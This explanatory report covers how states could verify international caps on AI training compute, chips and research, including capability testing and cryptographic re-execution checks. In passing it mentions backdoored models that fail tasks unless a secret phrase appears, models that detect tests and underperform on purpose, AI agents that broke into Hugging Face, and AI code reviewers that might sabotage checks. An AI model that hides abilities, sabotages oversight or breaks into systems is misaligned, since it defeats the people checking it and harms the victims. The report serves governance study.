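Hidden chips may not use enough electricity to reveal them. A data centre with 5,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips needs about 6 megawatts, according to Scher and Thiergart, about as much as 5,500 American homes. Around 500 data centres worldwide already had more than 10 megawatts. Scher and Thiergart think a search for unusual buildings would probably miss many secret sites, so inspectors should track the chips from the factory.

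Electricity data are more useful at a declared site. At 1.2 kilowatts and 10^15 FLOP per second, a chip can perform at most 3 × 10^18 FLOP per kilowatt-hour. A site that used 100 million kilowatt-hours cannot have performed more than 3 × 10^26 FLOP. But an inspector has to know which chips are inside, because newer ones do more with the same power. Scher and Thiergart cite an efficiency improvement of about 1.6 times a year. At that rate, the same electricity would be enough for about 2.6 times as much computation after two years.

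A tamper-detecting power meter could send its readings to the other state automatically. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that the meter could not reveal anything about the computation itself.

### Accounting for the hours

Counting chips can't show that a large owner is complying, because its chips could easily complete a forbidden run. The owner has to show that they were used for something else. Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting. The operator records what its chips did, inspectors verify as many of the entries as they can, and both sides check whether the unverified hours would be enough for a violation.

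The 100,000 chips in the example provide 216 million chip-hours in 90 days. A forbidden run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million of them at 40 per cent utilisation, so the operator has to account for at least 147 million, or 68 per cent. If the inspector assumes full utilisation, the run needs only 28 million, and the operator has to account for 87 per cent.

Scher and Thiergart suggest that verification should do more than this and make a forbidden run take more than 100 times as long as it otherwise would. All 100,000 chips together could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days. For that run to take 100 times as long, the operator would have to account for 99 per cent of its chip-hours.

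Honest records can also show less computation than the chips performed. During training, chips often repeat calculations because storing the earlier results would take too much memory, so a developer might declare a run of 10^25 FLOP when the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. If inspectors accept the difference as repetition, a dishonest operator could use the same explanation to hide other work.

Inspectors can rule out training during some hours without knowing what the chips did, for example when the chips had no power. More usefully, operators could divide their chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and only slow ones to the outside. A large training run has to exchange large amounts of data among thousands of chips, whereas a group of this size can answer users' questions and send out only short texts. Inspectors would check the cables and network equipment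 and leave cameras behind. Scher and Thiergart consider this one of the most promising near-term checks because it needs no access to code and no new AI chips. However, it would hinder legitimate work with images and video, and it would become less reliable if engineers learned to train models over slow connections.

AI developers are already learning to train models across distant data centres. In one of Scher and Thiergart's examples, a state spreads 100,000 chips over 20 data centres, with 5,000 in each. Even if that made training 30 per cent more expensive, a determined government could afford it. Inspectors might then have to watch sites with only a few thousand chips, or even a few hundred.

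Training is harder to recognise from outside when nothing restricts the connections. A chip training a model might run at 40 per cent of its peak speed, while one answering users might run at 20 per cent. But a state could disguise its training by slowing it to 20 per cent, which would make it take twice as long. For most of the remaining hours, inspectors would need some check on what the chips computed.

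### A fixed cap that loosens every year

Even if the accounting works perfectly and nobody exceeds a cap of 10^26 FLOP, the models that developers can train within the cap will still improve as algorithms become more efficient. Effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, measures this improvement. If methods become three times as efficient each year, a run of 10^26 FLOP two years from now will have an effective compute of 9 × 10^26 FLOP. Training an equally capable model with today's methods would take nine times as much computation.

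The table gives the results for three published rates. The last column shows how many chips a developer would need after two years to match the original run, still in 90 days and at 40 per cent utilisation.

| Efficiency gain per year | Worth of a 10^26 run after two years, in base-year FLOP | Chips needed to match the original run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10^26 | 32,000 |
| 3 times | 9 × 10^26 | 3,600 |
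| 6 times | 3.6 × 10^27 | 890 |
| 16 times | 2.56 × 10^28 | 130 |

A fixed cap would still slow progress considerably. The computation used for the largest models has been growing about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). If that growth continued and efficiency improved threefold a year, effective compute would grow 225-fold in two years. It would grow ninefold if physical computation were fixed.

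### Why the estimates disagree

The threefold rate, the oldest of the three, comes from the same 2024 study of models from 2012 to 2023 that produced the 22,000-fold estimate. Scher and Thiergart also use this rate. The study's main result, as quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, is that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a gain of 2.8 times a year. The same post lists two similar estimates. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, guessed about four times a year, and a separate 2025 paper by Gundlach and colleagues, which looked at open models and allowed for the falling price of hardware, estimated about three.

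The sixfold rate is from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who placed 179 models on a single scale of capability using their scores on 38 tests. They then had to separate the gains due to extra computation from those due to better methods, for which they used the equation

C = k ln F + b

C is a model's capability, F is the computation used to train it, k is the benefit from extra computation, and b rises as methods improve. To estimate k, Ho and colleagues compared models of different sizes from the same family, because a family shares one training recipe. The average k was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

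Ho and colleagues had suitable data for only three model families, all from Meta's Llama series, with four models in each. Taken separately, the families give rates of 4, 5 and 20. After also allowing for statistical error, they put the range at 1 to 50, so the sixfold rate depends heavily on how a dozen models from one company responded to extra computation.

The 16-fold rate instead measures how quickly developers learn to match an existing capability with less computation. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tracks the least computation any model had used to reach each of a series of capability levels. The median decline was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average gave about 60-fold.

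This is catch-up progress. Frontier progress is the improvement in the most capable models that comes from better methods, for a given amount of computation. Catch-up can be faster, partly because of distillation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes an early example in which a distilled model kept 97 per cent of the original model's capabilities with about 3 per cent of the original's training computation.

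An arms control official would need both measures. The catch-up rate helps show how small a hidden cluster could be and still reproduce last year's dangerous model (the last column of the table). The frontier rate helps show how far the best laboratory could advance while obeying the cap, though the 16-fold row is probably too high for that purpose.

The 16-fold figure is also rough. The rates for individual capability levels ranged from about 2-fold to about 30,000-fold a year. A critic commenting on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* took this spread as a sign that the method was unreliable, and added that newer models were more likely to be tuned to the tests. When the analysis was rerun without two models that the critic suspected of distorting the results, the weighted average fell to 44-fold, while the median stayed at 16-fold. The post's forecast for the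 following year was about 20-fold, with an 80 per cent chance of a result between 2-fold and 200-fold.

Epoch AI found published estimates of algorithmic progress ranging from about 1.1 to 300 times a year. Its own best guess is about 10 times, probably between 2 and 50. The rate is hard to measure partly because companies often don't disclose how much computation they used. Tests also become too easy within a few years, so researchers can't follow one measure for long. The estimates miss much of the progress in post-training, the work developers do on a model after its main training. Better data may also account for much of the gain that researchers attribute to algorithms.

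A cap might itself reduce the rate of algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues found in small models that the transformer's advantage over its predecessor grew with the amount of computation. Epoch AI suggests that some of the measured progress may come from applying a few such methods in ever larger runs. If runs stopped growing, that part of the progress would stop too, and the cap would loosen more slowly than the table implies. But Epoch AI also points out that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training computation.

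### Equal chips, unequal strength

A cap that allows two states the same number of chips could still leave them unequal, because one may have more efficient methods. Suppose states A and B agree to hold 100,000 chips each, and A's methods are four times as efficient. An inspector would certify parity, although A has four times the effective compute. If both sides' methods then improved at the same rate, the cap would preserve that ratio.

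B could ask for 400,000 chips to make up the difference, but both sides would first have to agree that the ratio is four. A would have every reason to say it was two, and B might claim it was eight. A could settle the argument by showing its methods, but B could then copy them, and the ratio would fall towards one even if neither side's chip count changed. A treaty that promised equal capability would therefore depend on knowledge that A wanted to protect.

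Differences of this size are plausible. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Among smaller models, they estimated that some developers used computation up to 61 times as efficiently as others. Even among models from the same company, those at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th, after adjusting for release date. A single ratio between two countries would therefore hide a lot of variation.

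Mertens and colleagues also found that computation explained 80 to 90 per cent of the performance of the most capable models. But the computation behind the top model grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period they studied, enough to outweigh most differences in method. If a treaty held leading powers to the same computation, computation would no longer cause differences between their models, and know-how would account for more of the differences that remained.

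Their figures also suggest that a fourfold advantage in computation would lift a score of 50 per cent to about 62 on the test they used. Ten times as much computation raised the log-odds of a correct answer (the natural logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) by 0.79, so four times as much would add about 0.48. A would have a clear lead, but far less than four times B's ability. Whether the lead mattered in a conflict would depend on what A's model could do that B's could not.

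These estimates don't isolate the effect of secret methods, because the difference between companies includes better data and training on other models' answers as well. The estimates also assume that each company's advantage stayed constant for two and a half years.

### Lowering the cap on a schedule

States could respond to improving methods by lowering the cap every year. If efficiency triples annually, a cap of 10^26 FLOP would have to fall to about 3.3 × 10^25 after one year and 1.1 × 10^25 after two to keep effective compute constant. Negotiators could write the schedule into the treaty, and inspectors would still count chips and hours.

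The schedule would have to assume a rate of progress, and any error would compound each year. If the treaty assumed a factor of 3 a year and the true rate was 6, effective compute would quadruple in two years. If it assumed 16 and the true rate was 3, the cap would shrink over the same period to about 4 per cent of its original effective level, and the laboratories would press their governments to abandon it. States could review the rate each year instead, but the best evidence about the newest methods would be inside the laboratories, and each state would be tempted to argue for the figure that suited it. Published models would be a safer guide, although they are better evidence of catch-up than of progress at the frontier.

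A lower cap is also harder to police. If efficiency improved sixfold each year, a cluster of about 890 chips could match the original forbidden run after two years, using about as much electricity as a thousand American homes. Scher and Thiergart warn that inspectors may have to monitor smaller and smaller sites as efficiency improves. Inspections would cost more and become more intrusive as the cap fell, eventually reaching universities and ordinary businesses.

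The reductions would not bring A and B closer to parity either. If both cut their computation by two-thirds and A's methods are still four times as efficient, A would keep its four-to-one advantage. A lower cap also would not affect existing models. A state could keep running them, fine-tune them, or use their answers to train smaller models well below the new limit.

A schedule might still be enough for states that only wanted to slow the race. It would keep the training of the largest models within agreed limits and give each side some warning if the other broke out. Neither side would need to know the other's exact efficiency for this.

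### What hardware records give away

Even a chip count reveals basic facts such as location and computing capacity, which the UN Scientific Advisory Board warns could give away other strategically sensitive information. A rival could use a list of data centres to target missiles or cyberattacks. A state can't easily move a data centre, so the list stays useful after the inspectors leave. Tracking devices that report only a chip's general location would give away less. Scher and Thiergart advise against putting AI data centres in sensitive military facilities, where inspectors would also be close to unrelated secrets.

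Capacity figures would help a rival estimate how soon the other side could train its next model. They could also embarrass a government that had exaggerated its strength, much as Britain feared when it refused inspectors between the world wars. A complete register of China's chips might also show American officials which ones had reached the country despite export controls.

Inspectors might also notice bottlenecks, such as chips left idle for lack of electricity or fast connections. A rival could use that information to choose which components to deny the other side. Detailed use records reveal more, because high utilisation on a very large run suggests that a laboratory has solved difficult engineering problems, though it doesn't show how.

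The total computation of a run reveals much less. Researchers often estimate it as 6 × the number of parameters × the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. An inspector who saw only a total of 10^26 FLOP could not tell, for example, whether the run had trained a model with one trillion parameters on about 17 trillion tokens or a model half that size on about 33 trillion.

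## Which AI caps would need someone to examine models, code or training methods?

An inspector who knows only how much computation a training run used can't tell what the finished model can do or whether its developers used a forbidden method. That doesn't matter if the treaty limits only computation, but checking most other rules would require access that is more likely to expose the developers' secrets.

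### From the rule to the secrets

The table follows five kinds of rule from the evidence an inspector needs to the secrets that this evidence could expose.

| Rule | Evidence an inspector needs | Secrets at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on chip stocks | The number and type of chips at declared sites, factory output, and a search for undeclared sites | Locations, total capacity, bottlenecks |
| Limit on training computation | The chip-hours each job took, and some way to test those records | The size and timing of runs; how well engineers use their chips |
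| List of permitted workloads | What the chips were computing, and sometimes what users asked a model to do | Code, weights, and the data of customers and government agencies |
| Limit on capabilities | Tests of the right model, without its safeguards, by people who know how to get the best out of it | The model's strengths and weaknesses; possibly its weights and training history |
| Ban on kinds of research | Code, experiment logs, research plans and interviews with staff | Unpublished methods, failed experiments, future plans |

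Chip stocks and training computation are quantities, so an inspector can compare a measurement with a number in the treaty. Rules on workloads, capabilities and research depend on what a computation contained or what it was for.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, examines which agreements states could verify immediately and which would take five years of serious preparation. Harack, Trager and colleagues deliberately assumed difficult conditions, in which developers can train large models across many small data centres, algorithms improve quickly, and armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work that a treaty might have to cover.

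Even so, they concluded that states could already verify an agreement to pool AI resources for a common goal. States could also verify deals to share chips or knowledge about AI risks, if the giver could tolerate some risk of misuse. States could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but probably could after five years of work. Rules for AI-enabled weapons would still be hard to verify then, because the devices move around and armies don't want outsiders examining them.

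The main difficulty is proving that a computation followed a rule. Satellites and spies can reveal the outline of a rival's computing industry, but they can't reliably show what all its chips are doing. The owner's hardware must therefore produce evidence that the other side can believe. New features on AI chips would take years to spread, and nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Harack and colleagues think engineers might build separate monitoring devices, such as ones for network equipment, in as little as several months. Software in a data centre that both sides had vetted would then check the confidential records.

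A chip census needs none of this. For rules about content, the five-year forecast depends on governments deciding to pay for a system that nobody has built. The system would need software that could distinguish permitted work from forbidden work. Keeping a training program secret during a check doesn't help if nobody can define what the check should look for, a problem that Harack and colleagues list among the areas that need more research.

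### Watching what a model is used for

A treaty might let states run their existing models but not train new ones. Inspectors could make large training runs impractical without reading any code, by limiting the connections between groups of chips. Checking that an existing model wasn't doing dangerous work, such as designing its successor, would be much harder, as Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. In August 2025 they thought this mattered little, because existing models didn't obviously seem capable of such work. A year later, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI.

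To enforce a rule against such work, someone or something has to read what the model is doing. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) describes software that would classify users' requests, the tools a model uses and the answers it gives. Many AI companies already run similar software to catch prohibited uses. Adding AI research to the list would be fairly easy, but proving to a foreign inspector that the software covered every chip would be much harder. Users or the models might also disguise the work.

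These records could be as sensitive as the training code. A laboratory's engineers may use its models to write that code, so a log of their requests could contain the methods inspectors are not supposed to see. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would allow more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors at sensitive sites, though Scher and colleagues acknowledge that states might consider unequal treatment unfair. If no method gave enough assurance, operators would have to switch off the chips.

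### What a capability test can prove

A capability test looks less intrusive. The inspector sends tasks to a model on the host's computers and receives its answers. The weights stay on site, and the inspector does not need to know the training method.

An inspector who sees a model carry out a forbidden task has good evidence that it can, but learns much less from seeing it fail. Suppose a model completes a banned cyberattack once in every 1,000 attempts on average. An inspector who runs 300 tests has about a 74 per cent chance of seeing no successes. With 3,000 tests, the chance is still about 5 per cent. A government that owned the model could run 10,000 attempts and expect about ten to succeed.

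These figures also depend on the inspector knowing the best way to use the model. Developers often make public models decline dangerous requests, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains, so a model that refuses a task may still be able to do it. Other abilities might appear only after a little extra training. A state could even train a model to fail a certain kind of task unless the request contained a secret phrase. Inspectors would need deeper access to rule out these possibilities.

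| Access | What the assessor could check | What the host would expose |
|---|---|---|
| The public version | What an ordinary user can get the model to do | Its answers |
| A version without safeguards | Whether refusals hide an ability | Answers on the most dangerous subjects |
| The reasoning the model writes before it answers | Whether it seems to recognise the test or fail on purpose | Worked solutions that a rival could use for training |
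| Fine-tuning on the host's computers | Whether a little more training brings out an ability | How the model responds to training |
| Training records and staff | Whether developers trained it on the test questions, or trained it to fail | Much of the training recipe |

An assessor can fine-tune a model without seeing its weights by supplying examples and letting the host's machines do the training. But access to training records shows the assessor the know-how that the test seemed to protect.

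Even the deepest access would not currently settle whether a model stays within a limit on its capabilities. Scher notes that nobody can yet put a firm upper limit on what a model can do, and that evaluators lack methods that work reliably on models that can increasingly detect when they are being tested. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that it was very difficult to generalise from test results beyond the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher and co-author of the Oxford report, added that evaluations become less accurate when they cover several models working together rather than a single model.

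An inspector also has to know that the host has presented the right model. A government could offer a weak model and keep a stronger one elsewhere, much as it might present a dummy warhead for dismantling. The inspector would need to confirm that the tested model is the one the government uses, which may require a digital fingerprint of the weights.

The inspecting state has secrets to protect too. If it shares its test questions in advance, the host can train a model to pass or fail them, so Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep part of their tests secret. But a host that runs a rival's secret software next to its best model has reason to fear that the software will copy information. The researchers suggest developing ways to show that a private test does only what its owner claims, but accept that these may never be perfect.

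One recent investigation shows how hard it can be to get complete evidence, even from a company that has agreed to help. After AI agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, the non-profits Redwood Research and METR investigated. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that they planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. An inspector from a rival state could hardly expect easier access, and might not know enough to notice such gaps.

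Capability tests are more useful for flagging possible violations of other limits. If a treaty already restricted computation and research, a sudden improvement in a state's models would suggest that someone had broken the rules. Scher would treat this as a reason to investigate, because researchers can't yet predict well how changes in data, methods and computation affect what a model can do. The investigators would then want to see the training records.

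### How a research ban would work

Scher and colleagues propose the most demanding rules of this kind. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and believe that artificial superintelligence (AI much smarter than people at every mental task) could lead to human extinction. Their draft treaty would stop progress towards it for as long as necessary, possibly decades. A coalition led by the United States and China would administer the treaty.

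The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, about a quarter of what DeepSeek used for its R1 model. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility. A developer with 16 H100s would need about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one.

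They include a research ban because better methods would gradually defeat these limits, until inspectors had to monitor home computers. A single discovery could also suddenly help a violator. They cite an estimate that the transformer cut the computation required by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

The ban would cover new ways of training general-purpose AI that greatly increased its abilities or reduced the computation needed. It would also cover training methods designed to avoid the monitored sites or the thresholds, as well as more efficient AI chips and better ways to manufacture them. States could not fund, teach or publish prohibited work. Researchers could continue to develop AI for particular jobs, such as diagnosing disease, discovering drugs or driving cars. An international office would decide which borderline projects to forbid and which to allow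 under supervision, and would revise the categories as the field changed.

It would face many difficult decisions. A technique that helps a medical model learn from fewer examples might do the same for a general-purpose model, and its inventors may not know this when they start.

Chip monitoring would miss much of the forbidden work. Scher cites his colleague Peter Barnett's study of the innovations behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of those innovations with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. The draft treaty leaves clusters twice that size unmonitored, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find them all.

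Inspectors would therefore have to watch people as well. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research. American and Chinese officials would interview those who had worked on forbidden subjects or were working on related ones, and each researcher's own government could supervise the interview. Inspectors would track where these people worked, and both countries would place auditors inside selected organisations.

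Scher lists 28 possible measures, including polygraphs, sting operations and software that monitors employees' computers. He expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the most effective against hidden projects. His suggested model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. A treaty might also promise asylum to a whistleblower's family.

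If a secret team invents a better training method on eight chips, inspectors will probably not notice unless someone reveals it. The team then needs a larger training run to find out whether the method still works at scale. If it uses a monitored data centre, reviewers compare its training code with a list of approved methods, and a method that isn't on the list is evidence of forbidden research. The reviewers never see code that runs in a secret data centre, which is why Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem.

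Inspectors could compare an unpublished method with the list. They would only have to recognise that the method was new, without understanding why it worked. But companies already have unpublished methods, and when the treaty began they would have to submit them for the list or stop using them in monitored runs. Even an honest company might therefore have to disclose its best ideas to somebody.

An AI system could review the code and report only whether it broke a rule. The two sides would have to agree that the reviewer saw all the relevant code, that nobody could trick it, and that it wasn't sabotaging the check. It would also make mistakes. If a laboratory made 10,000 code changes a month and the reviewer wrongly flagged 1 per cent of them, people would have to examine 100 innocent changes every month. Many of these would probably contain the laboratory's newest ideas, because the reviewer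 would be looking for unfamiliar code.

A research ban is the most intrusive of these rules because inspectors have to examine the know-how that a state wants to protect. Chinese officials who interview American researchers about permitted work, or American officials who interview Chinese researchers, have an excellent opportunity to learn about that work. Reviewers can check a particular training run, but they can't show that nobody in a country is working on a forbidden idea. Scher also warns that governments could misuse some of the measures for political repression.

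The cap on training runs would limit the use of a stolen method only while the treaty lasted. A state preparing to leave could collect methods first and use them afterwards. Before letting inspectors in, a host would therefore have to consider how long the treaty was likely to last.

Scher is uncertain how well states could verify a ban. He guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level if governments made the work a crime, but calls the figure speculative. Whistleblowers might also become less useful once AI systems can do the research themselves, because a secret project would still need chips but would involve few people who might report it.

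### Evaluators inside the laboratory

AI companies have started to negotiate a limited form of this access for themselves. In September 2026 Anthropic's head, Amodei, proposed that every leading AI company accept embedded evaluators, outsiders with continuing access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company followed its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess training processes as well as finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks, and committed Anthropic to the idea whether or not its competitors followed. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his claim that they could check a company's practices "at the level of nuts and bolts".

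Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said his company would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. At the end of September both companies signed a voluntary White House accord that included a promise to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. Reuters noted that the accord did not specify how the reviews should work.

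Anthropic chose the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, and Accenture's AI business, Faculty, is in charge of the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work and that the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. In an open letter, a group of evaluators had argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess.

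OpenAI was still finalising contracts with its assessors in October, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). The company had just dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputed this. In November, Amodei reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and proposed that legislation include them.

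People familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that the companies feared evaluators would take proprietary information to rivals. The two sides discussed having employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. The first measure resembles escorting inspectors at a missile base. The second would stop evaluators from taking a method straight to a competitor, but they could still remember it in a later job.

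Another person told Reuters that a company's most valuable secrets can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions. Anthropic said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it removed confidential information and let evaluators disclose that it had made major redactions.

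Outside evaluators who depend on companies' invitations have a reason to be tactful. METR and Redwood stood by their findings on the Hugging Face attack, but acknowledged that while writing and editing their report they had considered the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents.

Embedded evaluators could catch much that outside tests miss, and their work would show which records an inspector needs. But the companies choose these evaluators, and Anthropic pays its first one, so China would have little reason to treat their reports as proof that the United States was obeying a treaty.

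### Why a rival needs more than a regulator's word

Chinese officials already have legal access to some of this evidence. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that the country's Interim Measures for generative AI services let regulators inspect training data and algorithms. The rules also govern how companies handle and label the data. They apply to companies that offer these services to the public in mainland China, though officials can then examine how the company trained the underlying model.

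The Chinese rules do not provide for an independent evaluator to stay inside a laboratory while it develops a model. AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, a separate document, recommends that developers check safety during training and names risks such as models that deceive their evaluators, but it is nonbinding guidance. The binding rules might not cover a model that a company or ministry kept for its own use.

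If the Chinese government wanted to obey a treaty, the inspections could help it catch a company that was secretly breaking the rules, and it would know which documents to ask for. An American government with similar powers could do the same, and both governments would have an interest in stopping such a company.

The arrangement fails when the government itself is cheating, because the regulator answers to that government, which can hide a secret project from it or tell it what to report. The rival receives a certificate of compliance whether or not the government is cheating, and can't tell if the certificate is true. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the chance of detection deters cheating, and a regulator that reports only to its own government doesn't increase that chance.

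A regulator's findings would be useful to a rival only if they came with evidence that the rival could test. For example, a foreign inspector might choose some of the regulator's cases at random and ask to see the original records. That would limit how much code the inspector saw, but the inspector would still need access to some of it.

### A monitor that belongs to neither side

A third party that told each side only whether the other was complying could in principle remove the trade-off between transparency and security, but both states would have to trust its competence and discretion.

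Nuclear rivals have rarely relied on such a monitor in two-party treaties. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues (2026) counted who carries out checks in 31 arms control agreements for *Who Watches?*, a short study from an online research sprint. The parties themselves carry out 58 of the 61 kinds of check in two-party agreements, while an institution carries out nearly half in agreements with more members. Institutions also carry out 9 of the 13 kinds of challenge inspection, in which one state asks for a check because it suspects another.

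Chennery and colleagues recommend that governments first oversee laboratories under two-party arrangements and prepare an international inspectorate for later. Their count shows what negotiators wrote into treaties, but not which arrangements worked best. It is also a weak guide to inspections of code. American and Russian inspectors could count each other's covered warheads because the covers hid the design, but covering training code would hide what an inspector had come to read.

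The CIA infiltrated United Nations inspection teams in Iraq, so international inspectors are not guaranteed to be independent. Once one side has infiltrated a neutral monitor, the country being inspected may obstruct the monitor even if it is complying, and the other side can mistake this for cheating.

Governments could infiltrate an AI agency in the same way. Suppose the agency placed 20 auditors in leading laboratories, and each had a 1 per cent chance per year of passing important secrets to a government. If those chances were independent, the probability of at least one leak within five years would be about 63 per cent, and a single leak might do lasting damage.

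The agency could hire people from countries with no leading AI laboratory, but few people can understand the newest training code, and many of them already work for the companies it would inspect. It could also use automated reviewers and call in people only to resolve alarms. Fewer auditors would then see secrets, but both states would have to trust the software.

Scher and colleagues chose a mixed system in which an international body would coordinate the work, but the United States and China would supply the auditors and conduct the interviews. Each government could then rely on its own people's findings, but it would have to give the other government's people access.

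An agency modelled on the IAEA could be a permanent body for comparing evidence from many places, a role that neither evaluators nor national regulators fill. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines 24 of the tools the IAEA uses to assess countries. The IAEA's analysts compare what a government declares with what inspectors find and with other sources, such as trade data and scientific articles, so a state that wants to deceive them has to keep all of these consistent.

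The IAEA also receives information that its members wouldn't publish. Under an AI version, a company could give the agency a complete, confidential inventory of the hardware in its data centres. Krawec rates this as difficult to introduce soon, because it needs a central body with the power to demand the reports. She is more optimistic about a public database of company announcements, research papers, patents and chip shipments, which independent researchers could start without government permission. The IAEA's database collects new material twice a day, and its analysts check the entries part-time.

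These tools would help most with hardware. The IAEA operates more than 1,400 surveillance cameras, according to figures that Scher and colleagues quote, and an AI agency could use similar equipment to watch chips in data centres. Its analysts could also notice an unregistered purchase or a scientific paper on a forbidden subject. But they would learn little about a method that a laboratory had tested on eight chips and never published, unless a member state let them read the code or someone in the laboratory told them.

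## Can a developer prove compliance without showing its methods?

David Sacks, a top AI adviser to President Trump, thinks the United States could not check a Chinese promise about AI. According to the Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026), he told Fox News in September 2026 that "we don't have trust and we can't verify". He contrasted this with the Cold War, when Ronald Reagan liked to quote the Russian proverb "trust, but verify" about missile treaties.

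Sacks would have a strong case if human inspectors had to read a rival laboratory's code, because neither government is likely to allow that. Five months earlier, Harack (2026) had argued in *AI Verification*, an article for the legal and security site Lawfare, that computers could read it instead. Unlike a human inspector, a program can check the code without retaining any of it, and both sides can examine the program beforehand to confirm that it reports only an agreed result. The United States and China could then check compliance with an AI treaty without learning each other's secrets.

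Harack accepts that trusting today's commercial products to withstand a determined attack by either country might be foolhardy. He thinks a stronger system would take a few years of research, engineering and policymaking. He and Sacks therefore disagree more about whether the remaining problems can be solved than about what governments could verify this year.

### One check from start to finish

Many of the proposals follow a similar sequence. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft by Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a detailed version. Nobody has built the whole system.

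Suppose a treaty lets a laboratory run only the AI models on an approved list. To check this, an inspector would want to see the requests that enter a data centre and the answers that leave it, but these contain customers' data and perhaps the laboratory's own code. The laboratory can instead record each request and answer in a file and give the inspector a cryptographic commitment to it. The commitment is made with a hash function, which turns the file into a short fingerprint, for example 64 characters long. Changing one letter of the file produces a different fingerprint, and nobody can work backwards from the fingerprint to the file. The inspector can't read the file but can tell later whether the laboratory has altered it.

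The check then goes as follows:

1. Network taps, devices that copy the traffic on a cable, sit on the links between the AI servers and the outside world. They hash everything that passes, slice by slice, without interpreting it.
2. Both sides receive the hashes. The laboratory recalculates them from its own copy of the traffic, to make sure the taps have sent nothing else. It keeps the original records and lists what each slice contains.
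3. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random and asks for the originals.
4. The laboratory sends those records to a mutually trusted cluster, a few guarded computers inside its own data centre. It also supplies whatever the cluster needs to repeat the work, including the model's weights.
5. The cluster confirms that the records match the hashes. It then re-executes the work by running the declared model on the recorded request and comparing the new answer with the old one.
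6. Software checks whether the work obeyed the rule, in this case whether the model is on the approved list.
7. The computers in the cluster compare their verdicts. If they agree, both sides receive the same short result, which need contain nothing more than the hashes that passed.

The last step resembles the red and green lights on a warhead detector. A laboratory that can't produce a record matching its hash fails the check. If the re-run gives a different answer, the two sides have to investigate whether the cause was cheating or a technical fault. They also investigate when the computers disagree with each other, in which case no result leaves the cluster.

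### Getting the same answer twice

Re-execution is most useful if an honest second run matches the first exactly. AI chips make this difficult because they round numbers heavily and add many of them in parallel. Suppose a chip keeps three significant figures and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with the 1,000, each 4 disappears in the rounding and the total is 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Over billions of additions, such differences can change a word in a model's answer, and a cheating developer could blame a mismatch on rounding.

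According to *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), modern software for running models can reproduce a run's results exactly if the verifier knows the conditions of the original run. These include the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions and how the operator split the model across chips. Only the number of requests a chip handles together changes from moment to moment, and the operator can log it as a single integer for each pass through the model, with negligible overhead. Cankaya reports exact replay on Qwen3 4B, a model with about four billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

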